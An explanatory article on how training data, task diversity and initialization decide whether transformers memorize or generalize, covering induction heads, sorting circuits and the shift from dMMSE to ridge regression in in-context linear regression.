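# How training data decide which algorithm a transformer learns

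## What it means for training data to select an algorithm

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Training adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. The procedure those weights carry out is the algorithm the network has learned. Often more than one algorithm fits the data. A network trained on a few problems, each repeated many times, can store them and look up the closest match. With enough different problems, the same network may instead learn a general method that also works on problems outside the training data.

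Most research on how training data select an algorithm comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers in this field would like to explain a mechanism once and then find it in other networks. If the mechanism depends on the training data, the explanation may hold only for networks trained on similar data.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words; in laboratory tasks, they are often numbers or images. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

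Attention moves information between positions. An attention head compares a "query" vector computed at the current position with a "key" vector at every position it can draw on, which in a language model means the current one and those before it. The better the match, the more that position contributes to what the head brings back. A layer usually has several heads working side by side. The feedforward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream, so that after $L$ layers a position holds

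$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the original token vector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses the practical value of this sum: researchers can split a computation into the contributions of single components. A circuit is a group of such components, with the connections between them, that together produce some behavior.

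Language models learn by predicting the next token. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the token that actually follows got a low probability. Laboratory experiments often score only the last answer in a sequence. An optimizer changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this over many batches of data. The initial weights and the order of the data are chosen at random in each run, and a number called the seed fixes those choices.

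### Answers from the context and answers from the weights

*In-context learning* means using examples in the input to solve a task, with no change to the weights. *In-weights learning* means answering from associations that training stored in the weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives an example with invented names, in which the prompt states that Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg and then asks where Cxx1h lives. A base language model put practically all its probability on Kjheergg, which it could only have got from the prompt. After finetuning, which is further training, the model put about 64% on another city, Kxxh, and 16% on Kjheergg. Kxxh appears nowhere in the prompt, so that answer came from the weights. For a different invented name, the finetuned model put 96% on the city in the prompt. A single network can evidently do both, and which one determines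 its answer varies from question to question.

### Why a low loss does not reveal the algorithm

If the prompt had named the same city that the network had memorized, the answer would not have shown which source the network used. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a training set in which both sources always gave the same answer. Every sequence contained the answer in its context, and the answers stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could either look them up in the input or memorize them. The networks switched from one method to the other during training while the loss kept falling.

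Sorting is an even plainer case, because networks trained on the same data distribution to the same accuracy still learn different algorithms. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to put 16 different numbers in order. All reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while others dropped to almost zero accuracy, and hardly any fell in between. At the baseline setting, 26% of 100 seeds produced a network that needed both attention layers (a "two-stage" solution), and the rest used only the first.

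The two-stage networks also sorted sequences much longer than 16 numbers, and the single-stage ones did not. Gatmiry and colleagues trace the failure to numbers that are close together. Single-stage networks cannot sort even a short run of consecutive integers. Random draws of 16 numbers almost never produce such a run, so the weakness barely raises the training loss. Longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close together, which causes the single-stage networks to fail. The training data did not determine which algorithm the networks learned because they contained so few of the inputs on which the algorithms differ.

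In this experiment, the initial weights determined which algorithm a network learned. When both layers' initial weights had a scale of 0.01, the split was 26 to 74. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 made every network two-stage, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 made none of them two-stage. Training data therefore select an algorithm only in combination with an architecture and a training procedure, and sometimes they only change how likely each algorithm is.

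### Two ideal predictors

In simple enough settings, researchers can write the candidate algorithms down exactly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe several such settings in a common form in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. A task $w$ is a hidden rule that generates sequences. The experimenter builds the training set $\mathcal{T}_{\text{train}}$ by drawing a finite number of tasks, called the *task diversity*, from a wide distribution $\mathcal{T}_{\text{true}}$. Each training sequence comes from one of these tasks, and the network has to predict the next item $s_i$ from the items so far, $s_{<i}$, without being told which task generated them.

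The *memorizing predictor* assumes that every sequence comes from one of the training tasks:

$$M(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{train}}} p(w \mid s_{<i})\, f_w(s_i \mid s_{<i}).$$

Here $f_w$ is the prediction one would make if the task were known to be $w$, and $p(w \mid s_{<i})$ is the weight that task gets. By Bayes' rule, the weight grows with the probability that $w$ would have produced the context. The *generalizing predictor* does the same with the whole distribution from which the training tasks came:

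$$G(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \int_{w \sim \mathcal{T}_{\text{true}}} p(w \mid s_{<i})\, f_w(s_i \mid s_{<i})\, dw.$$

The difference between the memorizing and generalizing predictors is easy to compute when the task is drawing balls from urns, one of the settings that Wurgaft and colleagues use. Suppose training used two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and that the wider distribution makes every proportion of red equally likely. The context shows ten draws, five of them red. Neither urn fits well, but the 20% urn is about eighteen times as likely to have produced that result, so the memorizing predictor puts the chance of another red ball at about 24%. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each color and gets 6/12, or 50%. If only two of the ten draws had been red, the answers would have been 20% and 25%. The two predictors nearly agree on sequences typical of the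 training urns and differ substantially only on sequences typical of unfamiliar urns.

For linear regression, the memorizing predictor is called dMMSE and the generalizing one is ridge regression. In every such setting, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks. A network that behaves like the generalizing predictor therefore has a slightly higher loss on those tasks than it could, which is part of what needs explaining.

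### The induction head

The ideal predictors describe what a network computes and leave open how. The best-known example of a "how" is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern: after A B … A it predicts B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favors "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers:

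1. The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The position that holds B now also carries the information that A came just before.
2. At the second A, the head in the later layer matches its query against that copied information. The match is with "preceded by A", so attention lands on B.
3. The later head copies B to the output and raises its probability as the next token.

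The circuit needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A share no information at the start. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. This is a sensible choice of input because the rule works for any A and B, while a memorized table of common word pairs would not help.

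### Finding out which algorithm a network runs

One approach is to compare the network's outputs with those of the ideal predictors. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this for linear regression by measuring the average squared difference between the predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues put the comparison on a single scale,

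$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $h$ is the network and $d$ a distance between predictions. The value is 0 for a network identical to the generalizing predictor and 1 for one identical to the memorizing predictor. A value of 0.5 is ambiguous. It could mean a blend of the two or something equally far from both, and one needs the absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues also report, to tell which. The method can only find algorithms that somebody has thought to write down. And a perfect match in outputs still says little about the circuit, since different circuits can compute the same function.

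Another approach is to test the network on inputs where the candidate algorithms disagree. These inputs are usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences of eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. Their test for in-context learning used characters the network had never seen and assigned labels at random for each sequence, so stored labels were useless. Their test for in-weights learning used familiar characters and labels but left the character to be labeled out of the context. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies the same design to pairs of tokens. One probe uses rare tokens whose pairing appears in the context, and the other uses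 common tokens whose pairing does not.

Such tests are easy to run, but a low score is hard to interpret, because a network can have stored an association and still fail to produce it in an unfamiliar setting. The networks that Singh and colleagues trained got every training sequence right, yet their accuracy on the in-weights test rose very slowly. The researchers attributed this to how much the test sequences differed from the training sequences.

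The remaining option is to study the network's internals by reading its attention patterns and weights and by *ablating* parts of it, that is, removing them to see what stops working. The sorting result rests on an ablation. Gatmiry and colleagues supported it with a more targeted intervention, forcing the second attention layer of two-stage networks to attend to a number they chose. The output switched to that number nearly every time. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across 34 transformers. Removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small networks, but most of their evidence for large models was correlational.

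Even a successful ablation may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logic functions such as exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Because the networks were so small, the researchers could enumerate the candidate explanations. They found many circuits that each reproduced the same network's behavior without error, and several incompatible algorithms that each passed the standard causal test perfectly. Larger networks leave more room for competing explanations, and nobody can list them all.

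### Why recurrence counts as evidence

Many explanations can fit a single network, so researchers look for further constraints, such as requiring the same mechanism to appear in networks trained independently. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) warns that anyone who studies only one network risks describing accidents of one training run. Schiffman trained three small transformers from different seeds on the same random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each network relied on a three-dimensional part of its 64-dimensional internal state, and those parts carried nearly the same information (correlations of about 0.99) in different coordinates.

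Three networks is a small sample, though. In the baseline sorting experiment, there was about a 40% chance that three random seeds would all produce the single-stage algorithm, and a researcher who trained only those three networks would have missed the other algorithm. Finding the same result in every network also doesn't rule out a flaw in the method of analysis, which could produce the same artifact each time.

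The idea that mechanisms recur is called the universality hypothesis. Its best-known statement is by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They compared the study of circuits to cell biology, which would make much less sense as a general science if every species had unrelated organelles. If the hypothesis were mostly false, they thought, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that work on small models might then be largely wasted. Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, in several image-recognition architectures, and also in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet. This change of data was mild, since both are large collections of photographs.

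Later authors have distinguished weak from strong universality. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines weak universality as networks converging on the same algorithms or computational patterns, and strong universality as networks converging on the same internal representations as well. The evidence favors the weak version. Later definitions also tend to require similar training data, which the 2020 sentence does not. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) limits strong universality to models trained on similar tasks and data distributions, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) refers to similar networks trained on similar data. Neither paper specifies how similar the data must be.

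The sorting networks suggest that this could matter a good deal. When the numbers ran from 1 to 64, nearly every seed produced a single-stage network. When they ran to 512, most produced a two-stage one. A team that worked only with the smaller range could have trained dozens of networks, found the same mechanism in almost all of them, and reported it as the way transformers sort. Checking for this error requires defining a *regime*, a range of data and training settings, without reference to what the networks learn. If the regime were defined as "data on which networks memorize", for example, it would be true by definition that networks in it memorize. One can then test whether a mechanism that recurs across seeds inside the regime also recurs outside it.

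## Linear regression: stored tasks or ridge regression

Linear regression suits the question because both ideal predictors have exact formulas and the experimenter can choose the number of training tasks. Raventós and colleagues used it to find out how many different tasks a transformer has to train on before it can solve new ones. Much of the later work on task diversity repeats or modifies their experiment.

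### The experiment

A task here is a list of eight numbers, the regression vector $\mathbf{w}$. To make a sequence, the researchers pick a task, draw inputs $\mathbf{x}_k$ (also eight numbers each) from a standard normal distribution, and compute a target for each input:

$$y_k = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}_k + \varepsilon_k,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_k$ has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The transformer reads 16 such pairs in order and predicts each $y_k$ from $\mathbf{x}_k$ and the pairs before it. One sequence therefore contains sixteen regression problems with the same $\mathbf{w}$. The network has no examples to go on for the first and fifteen for the last. The loss is the squared error, averaged over the sixteen predictions.

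Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from an eight-dimensional standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. The number of vectors, $M$, is the task diversity. Every training sequence uses one of these vectors, chosen at random, with fresh inputs and fresh noise. Storing the $M$ vectors could therefore help the network, but storing answers would not, because no sequence repeats.

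The main network, which Raventós and colleagues call the base model, had eight layers, two attention heads per layer and a vector of 128 numbers at each position. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all. That is two million sequences per task when there are 64 tasks, and about 3,900 when there are 32,768.

The researchers then tested each network on new sequences from its training tasks and on sequences from new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution. Both tests used the same kind of inputs and noise as training, so a new task differed from the training tasks only in its $\mathbf{w}$.

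### The two formulas

The memorizing predictor, dMMSE (for "discrete minimum mean squared error"), estimates the task as a weighted average of the training tasks:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\text{dMMSE}}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}}{e^{-E_1/(2\sigma^2)} + \cdots + e^{-E_M/(2\sigma^2)}}.$$

Here $E_i = \sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{x}_j^\top\mathbf{w}^{(i)})^2$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far. The weight of a task that fits badly shrinks exponentially, and after a few examples one training task usually has nearly all the weight.

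Ridge regression, the generalizing predictor, is

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\text{ridge}}_k = \left(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y},$$

where the rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the inputs of the examples so far, $\mathbf{y}$ holds their targets and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Without the term $\sigma^2\mathbf{I}$, this would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate toward zero, by exactly the right amount if tasks come from a standard normal distribution. No training task appears anywhere in the formula. Both predictors then multiply their estimate by the new input to get a prediction, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}^\top\mathbf{x}_k$.

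Suppose the training tasks in a one-dimensional problem are $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, and the network is tested on a new task, $w = 0.5$. The context holds one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The prediction from $w = 1$ is off by 0.5, so its likelihood is proportional to $e^{-0.5}$. The prediction from $w = -1$ is off by 1.5, so its likelihood is proportional to $e^{-4.5}$. The weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, and dMMSE estimates $w$ as $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$, while ridge regression estimates it as $0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4$.

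| True task | Examples seen | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.5$ (new) | one | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| $w = 0.5$ (new) | four | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| $w = 1$ (training) | one | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| $w = 1$ (training) | four | 1.00 | 0.94 |

All the examples in the table have $x = 1$ and no noise. On the new task, more examples make dMMSE slightly worse, because it puts more weight on the nearest task it has stored, while ridge regression gets closer to the correct answer. On the training task, dMMSE is right almost immediately and ridge regression needs many examples to get equally close, which is why dMMSE has the lower training loss.

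### Locating the threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the base model matched dMMSE's error on those tasks, the lowest possible, but did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. With more than 64, it began to do worse than dMMSE on the training tasks and clearly better than dMMSE on new ones. With tens of thousands, it performed about as well as ridge regression on both.

The network came to resemble ridge regression at a much smaller $M$ than dMMSE did. At $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks, dMMSE still did significantly worse than ridge regression on new tasks, and the network did not. This rules out the explanation that the network was simply imitating dMMSE at every $M$. Such a network would also end up resembling ridge regression, because dMMSE itself turns into ridge regression as $M$ grows and the training vectors fill in the distribution they came from.

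Another possibility is that the network had too little training to store so many vectors. In that case, more training data per task should push it toward dMMSE whatever the value of $M$. Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the batch size while keeping the $M$ tasks and the number of steps the same. Up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the network toward dMMSE and, from $2^{10}$ tasks on, measurably away from ridge regression. From $2^{15}$ tasks upward, the extra data instead moved it toward ridge regression, on both training tasks and new tasks. The researchers define the task-diversity threshold as the number of tasks at which the effect of more data reverses, which here lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$.

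Doubling the number of steps gave the same threshold as doubling the batch size. The researchers also kept the total number of sequences fixed while training with batches of 128, 256 and 512 for a million, 500,000 and 250,000 steps respectively. The resulting networks behaved identically, so only the total number of sequences per task seems to matter.

A network trained on $2^{12}$ tasks already beats dMMSE on new tasks, but it is still below the threshold, because more data would make it less like ridge regression. Telling which side of the threshold a network is on therefore requires comparing at least two networks trained on different amounts of data from the same tasks.

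Raventós and colleagues infer that the gradual change from dMMSE to ridge regression would become an abrupt phase transition if the data per task grew without limit. They extrapolate this from a fourfold range of data in the base model. The claim that networks above the threshold only ever approach ridge regression is also in dispute. Wurgaft and colleagues later measured the networks' distance from both predictors and found that they still drift slowly toward memorizing.

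### Longer training in a smaller network

The researchers tested the undertraining explanation further with a small model that had four layers and a vector of 64 numbers at each position. Its threshold was lower, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks (2,048 to 4,096), and stayed there when they trained the model on eight times as much data, in runs of two million steps.

The small model was cheap enough to follow closely during training. Well below the threshold, its distance from ridge regression on new tasks fell early on, reached a minimum, and then rose again as the network moved toward dMMSE. The step at which the minimum occurred, $t^*$, followed a simple law:

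$$t^* \propto M^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.47.$$

Doubling the number of tasks multiplied the time to reach the minimum, $t^*$, by about 1.4. Raventós and colleagues call $t^*$ the early stopping time because stopping training then gives the most ridge-like network for that $M$.

The law held only up to $2^{10}$ tasks. With more tasks, the distance from ridge regression was still falling when training ended at two million steps, although the law predicts that it would have started rising by then. The learning curves in these runs closely resembled that of a network trained on unlimited tasks, with a new vector for every sequence.

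If networks above the threshold were merely slow, we would expect $t^*$ to keep growing smoothly with $M$, so the break is decent evidence against undertraining. It is not decisive, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, declined to zero over the run, and that would slow any late return toward dMMSE. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were finite and that the learning rate declined in this way.

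### What moves the threshold

The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension of the problem doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. However, three points on a grid of powers of two cannot establish the form of the relationship. For this comparison, the researchers used a larger network, allowed twice as many examples as dimensions, and raised the noise in proportion to the signal.

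Even a rough proportionality is surprising, because covering the space of possible tasks takes exponentially more vectors as the dimension grows. This limits dMMSE. With about a million training tasks ($2^{20}$), its predictions on new tasks moved further from those of ridge regression as the dimension rose. The network's distance from ridge regression hardly changed, so it was not relying on having a training vector near every new task.

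Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small, over three orders of magnitude and found that the threshold fell consistently. But past the threshold, networks with more weight decay matched ridge regression less closely. The drop in the threshold led the researchers to suggest that ordinary training contains some implicit regularization, a built-in pressure toward simpler solutions, which could produce the switch to ridge regression without any weight decay.

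More layers or longer vectors raised the small model's threshold, but longer vectors made no difference in the base model. Raventós and colleagues suppose that capacity limits how much the small model can memorize, while the base model has more capacity than it needs. A rough count fits their explanation for the small model. Counting only attention and MLP weights, the base model is eight times as large as the small one, and its threshold is about eight times as high. But if capacity alone set the threshold, longer vectors should have raised it further in the base model.

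Given these results, a description of a regime has to include network size and weight decay as well as task diversity. For example, a training set of $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks is above the small model's threshold and below the base model's, so more data from the same tasks makes the small model more like ridge regression and the base model less like it.

The number also depends on how one measures it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in eight dimensions with a two-layer network of 2.65 million parameters and half the noise variance. Their fully trained networks behaved like dMMSE with up to 128 tasks and like ridge regression with 362 or more. Networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks were in between.

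Much of the gap between a threshold in the hundreds and one above 16,000 may come from the criterion used. Carroll and colleagues recorded where the networks ended up, whereas Raventós and colleagues recorded which way more data moved them. In the original experiment, too, the base model started to depart from dMMSE at around 64 tasks. The replication supports the general pattern but gives no reason to treat $2^{14}$ as a universal threshold.

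### How close the match to ridge regression is

A low average error on new tasks could hide a strategy that works well near the training tasks and badly elsewhere. Raventós and colleagues therefore tested networks along paths between pairs of training tasks:

$$\mathbf{w}_\alpha = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{w}_j\rVert}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha\mathbf{w}_i + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{w}_j}{\lVert\alpha\mathbf{w}_i + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{w}_j\rVert}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

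The direction matches a training task at $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, and is a blend of the two in between. Rescaling keeps the intermediate tasks from being unusual merely because their vectors are short, since the plain average of two random vectors tends to be shorter than either.

With $2^5$ training tasks, the network's error tracked dMMSE's along the whole path and was well above ridge regression's in the middle. With $2^{10}$, the network beat dMMSE in the middle but still had higher error than ridge regression. With $2^{15}$, it did as well as ridge regression even at the midpoint, where dMMSE failed for every number of training tasks the researchers tried.

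Another possibility is that the network stores all the training tasks imprecisely, and this blur may happen to help on tasks in between. Raventós and colleagues modeled this by replacing each stored task with a small normal distribution centered on it. In the one-dimensional example above, a blur with variance 0.25 around $1$ and $-1$ lowers the estimate after one example from 0.96 to 0.63, closer to ridge regression's 0.4. The researchers chose the amount of blur that performed best on new tasks, which favored the blurred-memory explanation because nothing in training would tune a network's blur for that purpose. From $2^{13}$ tasks onward, the network still did better than this model, which rules out uniform blur. A memory that is sharp for some tasks and vague for others would need a separate test.

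Raventós and colleagues conclude that networks learn the best predictor for the distribution their training tasks came from, rather than ridge regression by default, even though they have seen only a finite sample of that distribution. To test this, they drew each coordinate of the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Ridge regression was then no longer the best method for new tasks, so they used a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks for comparison. The threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and above it, more data improved performance on new tasks.

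All of these tests compare outputs. The one test that used the weights looked at the *loss barrier* between two networks, which measures how much the loss rises halfway along a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

$$\text{barrier} = L\!\left(\frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)}{2}.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two networks' weights and $L$ is the training loss. For most pairs of unrelated solutions, averaging the weights produces a network that implements neither solution, and the barrier is high. A low barrier suggests that the two networks are in the same basin of the loss landscape and have learned similar solutions.

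Raventós and colleagues trained four small models at each value of $M$, each on a different draw of tasks, and four more on unlimited tasks. For each $M$, they computed the barrier for all sixteen pairings of a finite-task network with an unlimited-task one, using the loss on the finite-task network's own training tasks. The barriers were large below $2^{13}$ tasks and small from about $2^{13}$ upward. The high-diversity networks were also closer to the unlimited-task networks in weight space.

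This is the best evidence in the experiment that a network trained on many tasks finds the same solution as one that never sees a task twice, but there are two reservations. First, the switch in behavior and the merging of the basins do not quite coincide. The small model's threshold is between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, yet a high barrier still separates a network trained on $2^{12}$ tasks from the unlimited-task networks. Second, and more important for the question of recurrence, all the networks started from the same initial weights and saw the same inputs and noise. Only the task vectors differed. Networks that start from the same weights are much more likely to end in the same basin, so the test does not show whether networks with different initial weights would arrive at the same solution.

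### What "non-Bayesian" meant

The paper's title calls in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian", which is confusing because ridge regression is itself a Bayesian method. A Bayesian predictor starts from a *prior*, a distribution over tasks that it assumes before seeing any examples, and updates it with Bayes' rule to get a *posterior*. The resulting predictor is dMMSE when the prior is the $M$ training tasks and ridge regression when the prior is a normal distribution, which is how Raventós and colleagues derive ridge regression.

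The paper claims only that, above the threshold, the network is not Bayesian *with respect to the tasks it trained on*. It was arguing against an explanation of in-context learning that was current at the time, in which pretraining gives a network a prior over the tasks in its training data, and the network uses the examples in a prompt to identify the relevant ones. Such a network could not solve a task that is far from all of its training tasks. The results fit this explanation below the threshold and contradict it above. An earlier workshop abstract by the same group, *The Effects of Pretraining Task Diversity on In-Context Learning of Ridge Regression*, describes the networks on both sides as behaving like Bayesian estimators.

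Later authors have mostly described the result this way. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) cites it as evidence that task diversity determines which prior a network follows. Wurgaft and colleagues reject the label. They think the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. A learner that starts with a bias toward simple predictors can rationally settle on ridge regression even though dMMSE fits the training data better, because dMMSE must store $M$ vectors and ridge regression does not.

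Everyone in this dispute agrees on what the networks did. The narrow claim can be tested, because anyone can compute dMMSE from the training tasks before training starts and then check whether the network matches it. Calling the network "Bayesian with some prior" rules out very little until somebody says which prior and why the network should have it. Wurgaft and colleagues do give a reason, and their account depends on the evidence for a simplicity bias.

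### What the outputs leave open

The networks in the original experiment output a single number for each prediction, and two predictors can agree on all such numbers yet have quite different posteriors. In the one-dimensional example, dMMSE and ridge regression both estimate $w = 0$ before any examples arrive. dMMSE's estimate is the average of $1$ and $-1$, and it assigns zero probability to values of $w$ near zero, while ridge regression treats those values as the most likely.

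Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) show in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that the ambiguity can remain after an example. They construct two priors over a two-dimensional task that give the same average estimate, $(0.5, 0.5)$, after a single observation. For one new input, one prior then implies a single cluster of likely targets, while the other implies two separate clusters. The average predictions are equal, so the squared difference between them is zero.

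To estimate the posterior itself, Aswadi and colleagues trained networks that output a probability distribution over targets, then used them to generate sequences. At each step, the procedure supplies a random input, samples a target from the network's distribution and adds the pair to the context. An ordinary least-squares fit to the completed sequence gives one value of $\mathbf{w}$, and many such sequences give a distribution of values. This distribution is the network's implicit prior if the context starts empty and its implicit posterior if the context starts with a prompt.

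In eight-dimensional regression with eight training tasks, the model's implicit prior was concentrated near those tasks. Given a prompt from one of them, its posterior closely matched the one dMMSE uses. As the number of training tasks grew, the posterior moved toward that of ridge regression, so the shift found by Raventós and colleagues is not just an artifact of comparing averages.

In one case, with eight training tasks and a prompt from a new task, the posterior matched neither predictor. The network may do something else on unfamiliar tasks, or the method may fail there because it assumes that the order of the examples makes no difference to the network in the long run. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which. The usual description of low-diversity networks as dMMSE is therefore safest for sequences from the training tasks.

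Carroll and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, on the outputs of all their networks throughout training. The analysis did not use the formula for either dMMSE or ridge regression, yet its second component correlated with the difference between them, which suggests that the networks really do vary along this distinction. However, the first two components together explained only 27.5% of the variation. Carroll and colleagues also caution that their networks may not approximate the ideal predictors faithfully on all inputs.

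The outputs also don't show how a network computes a ridge estimate. A program can do so by inverting a matrix, by starting from a guess and correcting it in many small steps (gradient descent), or by revising a running estimate after each example. These procedures give the same answer if run to completion. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) argues that transformers can in theory implement several algorithms for linear regression. The networks trained for that paper switched between algorithms depending on their capacity and the noise in the data. The paper also reports that probes, simple models trained to read information from a network's internal state, could recover intermediate quantities that such algorithms compute.

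Raventós and colleagues did not look for a mechanism, nor did they locate the stored vectors in the low-diversity networks. They note that other researchers had worked out by hand how a transformer's weights could perform gradient descent on a regression problem, but that more experiments were needed to determine whether trained networks match those constructions.

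## Linear regression: what kind of task variety matters

Raventós and colleagues measured task diversity by counting tasks. By that measure, a thousand nearly identical tasks are more diverse than a hundred very different ones, so the count may only be a proxy for the property that matters. They also tested only transformers, so their experiment doesn't show whether other learners would behave the same way.

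### Enough tasks to cover every direction

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a model simple enough to solve mathematically. It is a single attention layer with no MLP and no softmax, the step that normally makes a head's attention weights sum to one. Apart from one minor term, its prediction for a new input $\mathbf{x}$ is

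$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{x}^\top \mathbf{A}\left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i\mathbf{x}_i\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of examples in the context and $\mathbf{A}$ is a matrix set by training. Because $y_i$ is roughly $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}_i$, the average in parentheses points roughly along the task vector $\mathbf{w}$. The layer therefore gets a crude estimate of the task from the context, and training only has to learn how to correct it.

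Lu and colleagues let the problem dimension $d$ grow and scale the other quantities with it. The context length is proportional to $d$, since it takes about $d$ examples to determine a $d$-dimensional task. The number of training tasks $k$ is also proportional to $d$, since it takes about that many to learn how tasks vary in each direction. The number of training sequences $n$ is proportional to $d^2$, the number of entries in $\mathbf{A}$. The natural measure of task diversity is then $\kappa = k/d$.

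The generalization measure $g_{\text{task}}$ is the model's error on new tasks minus its error on the training tasks. It is zero for ridge regression, which does not use the training tasks, and large for a model that memorizes a small number of them.

When there are fewer tasks than dimensions, some directions in the space of tasks are missing from the training data. The model cannot learn to detect the part of a new task that lies in those directions. Once there are as many tasks as dimensions, no direction is missing, and with long contexts and plenty of data the gap closes completely:

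$$g_{\text{task}} = \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa < 1\\[4pt] 0 & \kappa > 1.\end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c = n/(d\ell)$. The factor $1-\kappa$ is the share of a typical new task's squared length that lies in the missing directions, which is one half for 50 tasks in 100 dimensions. With limited contexts and data, the gap is still nonzero at $\kappa = 1$ and shrinks roughly as $1/\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large.

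dMMSE needs exponentially many tasks to close the same gap, so the linear model clearly isn't a memorizer that happens to have stored enough examples.

Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax and MLPs in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. Plotted against $\kappa$, the gaps nearly coincided, and they approached zero somewhat below $\kappa = 1$. This is good evidence that the number of tasks matters relative to the dimension. (Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations match the formulas.)

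However, the transition at $\kappa = 1$ is different from the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. In eight dimensions, $\kappa = 1$ means eight tasks, and their threshold was above 16,000. Their rough thresholds for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions all correspond to $\kappa$ of about 2,048. Both transitions scale with the dimension, but they are three orders of magnitude apart. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that linear attention cannot express dMMSE, so it cannot switch to or from it. What Lu and colleagues call memorization is a failure to learn the missing directions. Their theory explains why a modest number of tasks is enough for generalization to begin, but not why a transformer trained on thousands of tasks still moves toward dMMSE when it gets more data.

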